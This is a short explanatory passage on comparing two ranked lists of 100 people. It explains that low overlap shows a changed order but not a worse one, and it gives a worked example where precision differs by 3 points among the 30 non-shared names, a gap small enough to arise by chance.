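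An overlap below the usual range is evidence that the order has changed, but not that the old order has become worse. Testing whether it has become worse requires the outcomes of the people who appear on only one of the two lists, because those on both count equally for each. Suppose two lists of 100 people share 70 names. If 12 of the 30 people only on the old list have the outcome, and 15 of the 30 only on the new list do, the new list's precision is 3 percentage points higher. With so few people, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.
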